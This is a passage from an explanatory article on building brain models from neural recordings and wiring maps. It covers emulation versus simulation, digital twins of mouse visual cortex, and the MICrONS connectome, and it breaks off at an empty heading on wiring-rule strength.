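# Brain models built from neural recordings and wiring maps, and whether they reopen the emulation route to AI

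## Three ways to model a brain from data

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a particular brain into software that reproduces the brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would, even in situations the original never encountered. Popular accounts call this "uploading", though the proper use of that word is disputed. Nobody has done it for any animal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the web forum LessWrong, describes faithful emulation as elusive even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a wiring map known for nearly forty years. The supply of data has grown since 2023. Neuroscientists now have very large recordings of brain activity and complete wiring maps of small brains, and they have built models from both.

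### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its input fibres, the dendrites, carry signals from other neurons to the cell body. *Neurons are Communicators*, a teaching text from I-LABS at the University of Washington, describes the cell body as "a collecting pool" for these signals. If the pooled input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief jump in voltage that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction with the next neuron, where the spike releases chemical messengers called neurotransmitters that cross a tiny gap. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Some neurons also have electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell.

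A fruit fly has about 139,000 neurons. A human has some 86 billion, with about 170 trillion synapses between them.

A neuron's behavior depends on more than its connections. Neurons differ in how easily they fire, and synapses differ in strength. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole circuits respond, and experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others. A wiring map mostly leaves out this "unmeasured physiology", so every model has to fill it in some other way.

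### Recording what neurons do

Electrodes give the most exact record of spikes. Researchers push a thin probe into the brain and record the voltage changes of nearby cells, millisecond by millisecond. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a recent probe for monkeys that has 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank. Experimenters can read 384 of these sites at a time. But a probe samples only the neurons along its track, hundreds or a few thousand of them.

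Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers use animals whose neurons make a protein that glows in the presence of calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the method now reaches about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. But it is slow, typically 1 to 30 frames a second, and the glow is only an indirect sign of spikes. *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal* (2021) compared the two by placing an electrode on each of 48 mouse neurons while filming them. Under the conditions typical of large-population studies, the film often revealed fewer than 10% of single spikes and about 20 to 30% of pairs of spikes. *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for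 imaging neural populations* (2023) found that newer indicator proteins produce large responses even to single spikes. Still, a model trained on calcium films learns to predict brightness, and how closely brightness tracks spikes depends on the indicator and the microscope.

Most human data come from brain scanners because scanning needs no surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after neurons become active, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. fMRI maps the whole brain but cannot resolve single neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG), which reads voltages from the scalp, tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly.

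No technique has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. By Zanichelli and colleagues' count, the closest approaches cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in *C. elegans*, at frame rates too slow to follow spikes. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, and experimenters often have to hold the animal's head still. Recording also shows only which neurons are active together. To find out which neurons drive which, researchers have to change the activity of some neurons, for instance with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on or off.

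### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can reveal single synapses. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People correct the software's errors, and this proofreading remains a bottleneck for mammalian brains.

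Electron microscopy shows a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. The images do not directly show which neurotransmitter a cell uses, which receptors sit at a synapse, or which ion channels (the pores that govern a cell's voltage) are in its membrane. These molecules determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place.

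Wiring maps are also easier to scale up than activity recordings. Microscopes can image fixed tissue for years, so mapping a mammal's brain depends on having enough machines and money. Activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Modellers of large brains will therefore probably have much more wiring data than activity data, and would have to infer how the neurons behave from how they look.

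### The 2008 roadmap

The standard plan for emulation already relied on that inference. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes the plan in three stages. The first is to scan a preserved brain, slice by slice, at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second, software interprets the images by tracing the cells, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating the parameters that determine how each part behaves, then stores the results in a database. The third is to use that database to simulate the brain on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings for it to sense and act on.

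The plan requires a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in.

Emulation requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer details don't matter to behaviour. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, since small eddies feed into large ones. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulation would be infeasible at any practical level of detail. The question is still open, though most participants in an informal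 poll at the workshop put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside compartments of each cell, with a few guessing higher or lower.

Sandberg and Bostrom also described levels of success. A modest emulation would produce generally brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. A better one would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. A still better one would resemble one individual more than any other and keep most of that individual's memories and skills. For insects and snails, they suggested training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still has the trained response.

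Some forecasters expected the first human-level AI to be a brain emulation. Hanson thought this "rather likely" in 1994, and in his later book *The Age of Em* he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Language models, which learn from text and need no brain data, reached general-purpose AI first.

### Emulation, simulation and digital twin

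Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation, and their footnote on the point is worth spelling out. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t) at time t, takes in inputs I and gives out outputs O. One rule, f, updates the state, and another, g, turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. The outputs must match because the two systems work the same way internally. Strict emulation of a real brain is impossible because brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard,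 which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

A laptop program can emulate an old games console by reproducing its processor and memory, and it will then run games that the program's author never tried.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate simulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

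A digital twin is a model fitted to recordings from a particular brain or brain region to predict its responses. Its parts need not match the brain's. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one built from recordings of the visual cortex of mice watching action films. The model predicts how a given mouse's neurons will respond to new films and images. By the formal test, even an accurate twin of this sort is a simulation unless someone shows that its internal rules are the same as the brain's. Researchers use the term "digital twin" more loosely. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) criticizes them for rarely specifying formally what a brain twin computes, and readers can learn little about what a model contains from the label alone.

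### Activity, wiring or behaviour

The first route, used for the mouse twin, is to fit a model to neural activity. Researchers record neurons while an animal sees or does something, adjust an artificial neural network until its outputs match the recordings, and then test it on recordings they held back. They don't need a wiring map or a theory of how the neurons work. However, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often don't determine a single set of parameters, so two networks that work quite differently inside can fit the same data. Experiments that switch neurons on and off help to distinguish between such networks.

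A modeller can instead begin with a connectome. In its simplest form, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the fly's connectome is a table with about 139,000 rows and as many columns, in which each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons. Most entries are zero. To turn the table into a working model, the modeller must specify which synapses excite and which inhibit, how much input makes a cell fire, and how quickly the effect of an input fades. Some of this information comes from other experiments or from software that predicts a cell's neurotransmitter from its appearance, and the modeller has to assume the rest.

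Neuroscientists have long argued about how much wiring alone can explain. In a public debate in 2012, Sebastian Seung held that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations, while Anthony Movshon held that one could know every connection and still not understand how the brain produces behaviour. There is now evidence for both views. Models built on the fly connectome have identified neurons that living flies use for particular tasks. But when Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University recorded from the fly's visual system, they found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks such models give a sketch of what a brain area does but become unreliable at the level of the single cell. That seems a fair reading of both sets of results.

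Many projects combine the two kinds of data, holding the measured wiring fixed and fitting the unknown quantities to recordings or to a task. But Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train to match recorded responses or behaviour.

The remaining route imitates behaviour, such as what a person writes, says or chooses, or how an animal moves, without using any data from the brain. The diary model is one example, and language models are another on a vastly larger scale. Behavioural data is cheap to collect, and no laboratory has to slice a brain or record from one. But the objection to the diary model applies to this whole route. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and behavioural data alone may not distinguish them until the situation changes.

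### Five questions to ask of each model

Headlines about brain models tend to report a single number, such as the number of neurons simulated or the accuracy reached. The following questions are more useful for judging a model.

1. **What was measured?** Spikes, calcium glow and blood oxygen are very different data. It also matters whether the wiring and the activity came from the same animal, which is rare.

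2. **What was fitted or assumed?** A model can contain every neuron in a brain and still give all of them the same invented properties. Success may then owe more to the fitting, or to some added component, than to the brain data.

3. **Does the model predict situations unlike its training data?** Held-back clips from the same films are an easy test. A new kind of image, or a task the animal never faced, is a harder one and closer to what emulation demands.

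4. **Do its internal parts match the brain's?** Good outputs cannot answer this. Researchers can compare the model's units with real neurons, or silence a neuron in the model and the same neuron in the animal and see whether the effects agree.

5. **Can it learn?** Most current models have frozen connections. The LessWrong memo estimates that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories. The rules of learning are also the hardest part to measure, since electron microscopy destroys the tissue and so can never catch the same synapse before and after a change.

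## A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built the mouse twin that Bai described. It is probably the best-known model fitted to neural activity alone. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still, 15 centimetres from a monitor. A microscope imaged its neurons six or seven times a second while a camera filmed its eye. The mice carried genes that made only their excitatory neurons glow, so the data exclude inhibitory cells. Software estimated each neuron's spiking from the glow and interpolated between the microscope's frames to give one value per video frame, about 30 a second. The model was trained to predict these estimates.

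### From video frame to predicted activity

The model is an artificial neural network made of four modules, which Wang and colleagues call perspective, modulation, core and readout.

A mouse moves its eyes, so the same video frame lands on different parts of the retina at different moments. The perspective module corrects for this. It uses the pupil's position in the camera image to estimate how far the eye has rotated, then traces rays from a simulated retina to the monitor. It looks up the video's brightness at each point where a ray meets the screen, and outputs the frame as it would fall on the retina.

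Visual neurons also respond differently when a mouse is running or alert. The modulation module takes the mouse's running speed, its pupil diameter and how fast that diameter is changing, and condenses their current and recent values into eight numbers.

Both outputs go to the core, which contains most of the network's capacity. Its first part applies small filters that each span a patch of the image and several successive frames, so they can detect movement as well as shape. No filter uses future frames. The second part is recurrent. It keeps a running memory by combining the new visual features and the eight numbers with its own previous state at each step. The core outputs 512 feature maps, each a grid that gives the strength of one learned visual feature at every place in the image.

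The readout converts these maps into the activity of particular neurons. Every recorded neuron has a position in the visual field, a list of 512 weights w and a constant b. The readout takes the 512 map values at the neuron's position at time t, written h(t), and computes the predicted activity r(t):

r(t) = exp(h(t) · w + b).

The dot stands for a weighted sum, and the exponential keeps the prediction above zero. In the model, two neurons in the same mouse can differ only in their position, weights and constant.

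Wang and colleagues trained all four modules together to minimise the sum, over all neurons and moments, of r − y log r, where r is the predicted activity and y is the recorded activity. This quantity is smallest when r equals y, and it suits signals like spike counts, which vary more when they are high. Using the more common squared-error measure instead changed performance by 9.6%. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%. The amount of training data had a much larger effect than any of these changes.

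### Why one core serves many mice

It is hard to collect enough data from a single mouse for a network to learn from scratch how the visual cortex transforms a film, because a session under the microscope lasts an hour or so before the mouse loses attention or the recording drifts. The transformation is similar from mouse to mouse, so Wang and colleagues pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas, and trained one shared core on all of it.

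They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules for each new mouse, using the new recordings to estimate each neuron's position and how it weighted features that the core already computed. A network trained on pooled recordings and then adapted to new animals using little data is called a foundation model of neural activity, by analogy with the language models that users adapt to many tasks.

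### Normalised correlation

To score the model, the researchers showed each mouse clips that they had kept out of training, and repeated each clip several times. They averaged a neuron's responses over the repeats and measured the correlation between this average and the model's average prediction. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1 here, because a neuron never responds to the same clip in exactly the same way and a handful of repeats doesn't average out all the noise. Normalised correlation divides the raw correlation by an estimate of the best score that the noise allows:

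CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_max = √[ (N × Var(ȳ) − mean Var(y)) / ((N − 1) × Var(ȳ)) ]

Here CC_abs is the raw correlation, N is the number of repeats, and ȳ is the neuron's response averaged over repeats. Var(ȳ) measures how much that average varies during the clips, and mean Var(y) is the variance within each repeat, averaged over repeats. If the neuron responds identically every time, the two variances are equal and the ceiling is 1. If its activity is unrelated to the film, averaging divides the variance by N, so the numerator and the ceiling are both zero.

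If a neuron's raw correlation is 0.42 and its ceiling is 0.60, its normalised correlation is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for. Since 0.70 squared is 0.49, the model has captured only about half of what it could have explained about this neuron.

Published scores are usually medians, so half of the neurons score lower. The measure also treats every difference between repeats as noise. Some of those differences surely come from the animal's state or from activity elsewhere in its brain, which an emulation would have to reproduce.

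### New mice and new kinds of image

Wang and colleagues first compared their network with the previous best model of its type, on the same recordings that model's makers had used, and found theirs 25 to 46% more accurate. They then tested the shared core on four new mice. Models built on it needed less than 30 minutes of data from each mouse to exceed a median normalised correlation of 0.65 on natural videos, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes.

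The team also tested five kinds of stimulus that appeared nowhere in the training data:

- still photographs
- drifting striped patches
- flashing dots
- noise patterns that drift in one direction
- fields of moving dots

The shared core helped with all five. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video took the model past 0.55, which the single-mouse models needed over an hour to reach. This is real generalisation, since a network trained on action films might have failed to predict responses to stripes. But its range is limited, because every test involved a head-fixed mouse watching a monitor with no task to perform.

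The last group of scores comes from the MICrONS mouse. After the recordings, other researchers sliced and mapped a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, so nobody could record more data from it. Each session had yielded only 33 to 53 minutes of usable training video. Models trained separately on each session reached median scores between 0.48 and 0.65, and the shared core raised these to between 0.58 and 0.76. Squaring the scores gives the share of explainable variance, which rose from roughly 23–42% to 34–58%.

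### Tuning and functional barcodes

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges or stripes at one angle. Wang and colleagues measured this tuning in about 30,000 neurons from three mice by showing the animals simple patterns. They then showed the same patterns to the mice's digital twins, which they had trained only on natural videos. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, the best angle differed between model and animal by a median of 4 degrees. For the top 43%, the median difference was 7 degrees. The remaining neurons are weakly tuned, so their best angle is less meaningful.

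Wang and colleagues call a neuron's 512 readout weights its functional barcode, because they summarise which visual features drive the cell. Some neurons in the MICrONS mouse were recorded in more than one session, and each such neuron's barcodes from different sessions resembled each other more than they resembled its neighbours' barcodes.

The barcodes also carry some information about anatomy, although the model was not trained on anatomical data. From the barcode alone, a simple classifier picked the correct visual area out of four 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 types of excitatory cell, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The cell types lie at different depths, and deeper cells give noisier films, so the classifier might simply have learned to recognise depth. To check, the team compared a classifier given only each cell's depth with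 one also given its barcode. The barcode improved the predictions, so it carries information about cell type beyond depth. Still, the classifier got the cell type wrong about two times in three, which is easy to miss in Bai's statement that the twin could predict the cell type of thousands of neurons. Related studies used the barcodes to predict the shape of some neurons' dendrites and which neurons connect to each other.

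### Inception loops

Andreas Tolias of Stanford, senior author on Wang and colleagues' paper, told Bai that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments and then try "the ones that are the most promising" in the real brain. Neuroscientists do this with a procedure called an inception loop, in which they record neurons, fit a model, use the model to design new stimuli, and show those stimuli to the same neurons to test the predictions.

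*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study invariance, meaning the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response strong. Searching for these changes in a live animal is nearly impossible because there are far too many possible images to show in the time available. On the first day of each experiment, the team showed a mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and filmed thousands of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Overnight, they trained networks on the recordings. The networks were smaller than Wang and colleagues' model and handled only still images, but they reached a median normalised correlation of 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

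The team then used the networks to find each neuron's most exciting image. They started from an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels to maximize the neuron's predicted response. Next they generated 20 more images for the same neuron, making them as different from each other as possible while keeping each predicted response to at least 85% of the maximum. The differences among these images showed which variations the neuron tolerated.

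On the second day, the team showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images drew on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, a little below the 85% that the model had predicted. To test whether any image close enough to the most exciting one would have done as well, the team altered that image in random directions, making controls that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 varied images. The controls drew only 55% of the response that the varied images did. Natural photographs chosen for their closeness to the most exciting image drew 63%.

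The images showed that many neurons divide their receptive field, the patch of the visual field that affects them, into two parts. One part must contain a particular fixed pattern, while the other can contain any crop from a particular texture. Physiologists had not described this arrangement before. Ding and colleagues tested the idea with images built for the purpose. Images that filled the whole receptive field with texture drew 31% of the response to the original varied images, while images that combined the fixed pattern with crops of texture drew 86%. Electrode recordings showed similar invariances, so the effect is probably not a by-product of calcium imaging.

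Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to detect the edges of objects, partly because almost all of the model neurons (99.1%) responded most to pictures containing a boundary between two regions. They ran that test only in the model, whereas some of the study's other claims went through the loop.

Ding and colleagues could not test the MICrONS twin's designed images in the mouse it modeled, because that mouse was dead. Instead, they built twins of three other mice in the same way and tested the designed images in those animals, where the varied images drew 80% of the maximum response. They then used the MICrONS twin to compare the invariance of connected neurons. Neurons tended to be more invariant than those that sent them signals, as theories of vision going back to the 1960s would predict. But the evidence is thin, because all of the connections came from just 19 sending neurons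 and the average increase was only slightly larger for connected pairs (0.16) than for pairs that passed close to each other without connecting (0.14), on a scale where the classic "simple" cell scores 0 and the classic "complex" cell scores 1.

Researchers can also invert a twin to work out what an animal was watching. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* describes adjusting a video until a model's predicted responses matched a mouse's recorded ones. The reconstructed ten-second films had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.57 with the originals, compared with 0.24 for earlier reconstructions of still images from the same region. Researchers can also replace some of the recordings with predictions. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) pooled the responses that several twins, including one of the MICrONS mouse, predicted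 for the same films into a virtual population of 116,705 neurons. Results from such a population need cautious interpretation because the twins compute their responses from the film that the decoder is meant to recover.

### Larger datasets and rival models

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) is the main successor to Wang and colleagues' model and involves several of the same researchers. The team assembled recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 323 sessions with 73 mice. During training, they hid parts of the data in 119 patterns and had the model fill in the gaps. One network can therefore predict neurons' activity from the video, their own recent activity, the activity of other neurons, or any mixture of these. It can also estimate the mouse's running speed and pupil position from neural activity.

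Willeke and colleagues tested whether brain models improve with scale as language models do. More data helped on every task, but larger networks helped only up to about 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and going to 300 million added almost nothing. They conclude that data is now the bottleneck. Their design leaves some doubt about what kind of data is needed. Three of the seven mice used for testing contributed more of their own sessions as the training set grew, so part of the improvement may come from having more data on those particular animals. Willeke and colleagues also suggest that the films and images may have been too uniform.

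Other species show a similar pattern. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, measured how well the internal features of more than 600 networks trained on images predicted recordings from monkeys and humans. Training the networks on more images improved the predictions at first, but the gains then levelled off. More neural data for fitting the link between network and brain helped most, and each doubling of that data brought a roughly constant gain.

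The public benchmark for mouse models is Sensorium, a series of competitions in which teams predict V1 responses that the organisers have withheld. On the 2023 competition, which used videos, OmniMouse scored 0.33 against 0.29 for the original winner. On stimuli of a new kind, it scored 0.30 against 0.22. These scores cannot be compared with the 0.70 or so in the earlier studies because they are correlations with single-trial responses, without any correction for noise, and so are bound to be much lower.

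Size had little to do with OmniMouse's lead in that competition. Willeke and colleagues averaged the predictions of five small networks, each with 5 million parameters and trained only on the competition's ten mice, and scored 0.332. The same procedure with their 80-million-parameter network, pretrained on the large dataset and then frozen, scored 0.327. Better design seems to have mattered more than the extra mice. *Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli* likewise reports that a rival model, ViV1T, predicted responses to natural and artificial moving images better than earlier leading models did, with fewer parameters.

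Accuracy is still rising, but slowly. The models from Wang and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues mostly score between 0.6 and 0.76 on the noise-corrected scale, which leaves between two-fifths and two-thirds of the explainable variance unexplained. OmniMouse has no published score on that scale.

### What the twin leaves out

Wang and colleagues describe their model as a beginning, since it covers only parts of the mouse visual system during passive viewing. It contains no inhibitory neurons, and calcium imaging at six or seven frames a second is too slow to show the timing of individual spikes. Its weights are fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from new stimuli. It takes running speed and pupil size as inputs but produces no behaviour. OmniMouse can estimate both from neural activity, but its data covers only spontaneous movements, and estimating running speed from recorded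 neurons is not the same as generating the decision to run.

This kind of twin differs most from an emulation in its internal parts. Each output of Wang and colleagues' model corresponds to a real neuron, but the outputs are not connected to one another. The readout computes them in parallel from the shared core. Silencing one modelled neuron would leave every other prediction unchanged, whereas in a brain it would affect the cells downstream. The model therefore cannot be used for one of the best tests of an emulation, which is to silence the same neuron in the model and in the animal.

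The core might still have arrived at the brain's own method by itself. Wang and colleagues made the MICrONS twin free to download, so others could check. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied its artificial units as a physiologist would study neurons, comparing their responses to moving patterns with recordings from the mouse retina and V1. The early layers did not resemble the retina. They included a large group of units that stayed active whatever the pattern was, and the retina has no such cells. The recurrent part was the most like V1. The readout then blended a great many specialised feature maps, each with its own stereotyped response, to fit each neuron. Bertram and colleagues call the result only a "partial digital twin", which is not surprising, since training rewarded the model only for correct outputs.

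Digital twins with similar prediction scores can still differ in how much information their internal features carry. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. Two of the networks predicted neural activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But the team could read the angle of a striped pattern from the first network's internal features 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the second. Across all eight networks, better predictors tended to have more informative features, so accuracy is a loose guide to what is inside a model. Lima and colleagues also state that digital twins are not mechanistic models of the cortex's circuits.

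The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand brains. The inception loops show that a model can be useful for designing experiments without sharing the brain's mechanism. Emulation also requires the mechanism, which more recordings of the same kind may not supply.

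## The MICrONS map: activity and wiring from one cubic millimetre

In functional connectomics, researchers record neurons in a living animal and then map the wiring of those same neurons, as MICrONS did in a mouse. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said it was pointless to ask for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) calls its dataset a first draft of that experiment.

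IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in the hope that studying the cortex's algorithms would improve machine learning. The mapped block measures 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres, according to MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site. It holds more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses. The block lies at the edge of V1 and includes parts of three higher visual areas, which exchange signals with V1.

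### From living mouse to wiring map

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the neural activity in 14 scans, when the mouse was 75 to 81 days old. In each scan the mouse watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a computer-rendered virtual world. Each scan covered only a few depths of the cortex, so the estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons are a total across all 14 scans. On the last day they injected a dye to make the blood vessels visible and imaged the whole volume, so that the vessels could later serve as landmarks.

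The Allen Institute in Seattle then prepared the tissue and cut it into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if several sections in a row were at risk. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to photograph 26,652 of the sections, producing two petabytes of images. The consortium built the map from a run of about 20,000 sections with no two neighbouring sections missing. An interruption to change the knife divides this run into two parts, which the team reconstructed separately. Nearly all the analysis so far concerns the larger part, which has 65% of the sections.

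At Princeton University, software aligned the images, traced the cells, and marked synapses and the two cells each one joins. The consortium compared the results with 8,611 synapses that people had identified by hand. About 96% of the synapses the software marked were real, and it found 89% of the real ones. Small synapses are harder to detect, so the missing ones are probably smaller than average. In a separate check of 191 synapses, the software picked the right pair of cells 98% of the time.

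The team still had to find each filmed neuron in the electron microscope images. They aligned the two sets of images using cell bodies and blood vessels visible in both, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons by eye, about a fifth of those recorded. Two automatic methods produced the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these matches agreed with the experts' choices 89% of the time. Researchers can therefore use the reliable expert matches or an automatic set about twice as large, in which roughly one match in nine is likely to be wrong.

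### Proofreading is the bottleneck

The tracing software sometimes cuts off part of a neuron (a split error), so that part's connections go missing, and sometimes joins pieces of different cells (a merge error), which adds connections that don't exist. The first automatic reconstruction had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects, and people and software have since separated almost all of them. By September 2024 the larger part of the map had received more than a million edits, but the smaller part has had no proofreading.

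Dendrites are thick enough for the software to trace well. The consortium found that the software had assigned 99% of incoming synapses to the correct cell before any proofreading. Axons are much thinner, and MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality* warns researchers not to analyse an axon's connections until someone has proofread it. So for most synapses in the map, the receiving neuron is fairly certain but the sending neuron is not.

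MICrONS Explorer's *CAVE Query* lists 2,304 proofread axons in the release of 28 September 2026, up from 1,433 in the consortium's 2025 paper. Proofreaders had followed 802 of the 2,304 as far as the images allow and the rest only in part. Some of the listed axons belong to cells outside the block, in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. Even with these included, the total is under 3% of the 84,035 neurons the consortium had separated in the larger part. The shortage of proofread axons is probably why Ding and colleagues had only 19 sending neurons in their comparison of invariance.

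By the consortium's figures, an axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon extensions in a week. At that rate, one person would need between 270 and 4,000 years to finish every axon in the larger part. Better software would shorten this, and the consortium hopes to use the million existing edits to improve the software.

Even for one of the best-mapped neurons in the mouse cortex, researchers know how the receiving cell responds to video at only about a quarter of the output synapses. This neuron, in V1, has 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to an object with a single nucleus, meaning an identifiable cell, and 359 end on fragments of dendrite that nobody has attached to a cell. Only 365 lead to neurons that the team has matched to a recording.

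### Neurons with similar responses tend to connect

Physiologists already knew that excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 connect more often if they respond to similar things, a pattern called like-to-like wiring. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern holds more widely. (A different Ding led the study on invariance.) They started with 148 sending neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 neurons that receive their signals.

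Like-to-like wiring could arise from geometry alone. If similar neurons sit close together, and axons form synapses at random with whatever they touch, then connected neurons will be similar even though no synapse favours similarity. Ding and colleagues therefore compared three groups for each sending neuron:

- neurons that receive at least one synapse from it
- neurons whose dendrites come within 5 micrometres of its axon but receive no synapse
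- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never come that close

The team measured how similar two neurons were by correlating their responses to the same videos. The mouse had seen only six repeated clips, too few for a reliable estimate, so the team ran 250 new ten-second clips through its digital twin and correlated the predicted responses. They tested this method in three other mice, using correlations measured from 30 repeated clips as the benchmark. The digital-twin correlations were closer to the benchmark than correlations measured from six clips.

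Connected neurons were the most similar, followed by the near misses and then the rest of the region. The order was the same within V1, within the higher areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Axons therefore tend to travel near the dendrites of similar neurons, and are more likely to form synapses with the more similar neurons within reach. The team repeated the analysis with the mouse's recorded responses in place of the twin's and again found like-to-like wiring.

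### Separating what a neuron detects from where it looks

Two neurons may respond alike because they detect the same feature, or because they cover the same part of the visual field. The twin can separate these, because its readout keeps a neuron's feature weights apart from its position. Ding and colleagues compared the weights of two neurons, w₁ and w₂, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|).

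This equals 1 when both neurons weigh the features in the same proportions, and 0 when their weights are unrelated. For position, the team used the angle between the two locations as seen from the mouse's eye.

They then needed a measure of opportunity. For each pair they added up the length of the receiving dendrite that runs within 5 micrometres of the sending axon, called L_d. Dividing the number of synapses, N_syn, by this length gives the rate at which closeness turns into connection. In V1 the average rate was only 1.12 synapses per millimetre, so most close approaches produce no synapse. The statistical model for the rate was, in simplified form,

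log(N_syn / L_d) = β₀ + β₁ × similarity + adjustments for the areas involved and the sending neuron.

A positive β₁ means that similar neurons form more synapses than their shared path would predict.

Axons tended to share a longer path with neurons that detect similar features and with neurons that cover a similar part of the visual field. Only feature similarity consistently raised the rate of synapses along that path. Overlap in the visual field generally made no difference to the rate, though within V1, pairs with more overlap formed slightly fewer synapses than expected. Which of the nearby cells an axon connects to therefore seems to depend on features more than location.

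The feature weights also predicted connections better than the neurons' preferred angles did. In the upper layers of V1, preferred angle alone showed no significant like-to-like effect, contrary to earlier studies. Connected pairs there preferred similar angles, but so did unconnected pairs. Ding and colleagues think this is because the block comes from a patch of V1 where many neurons share a preference, so the result may reflect the choice of one small volume.

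### How strong is the rule?

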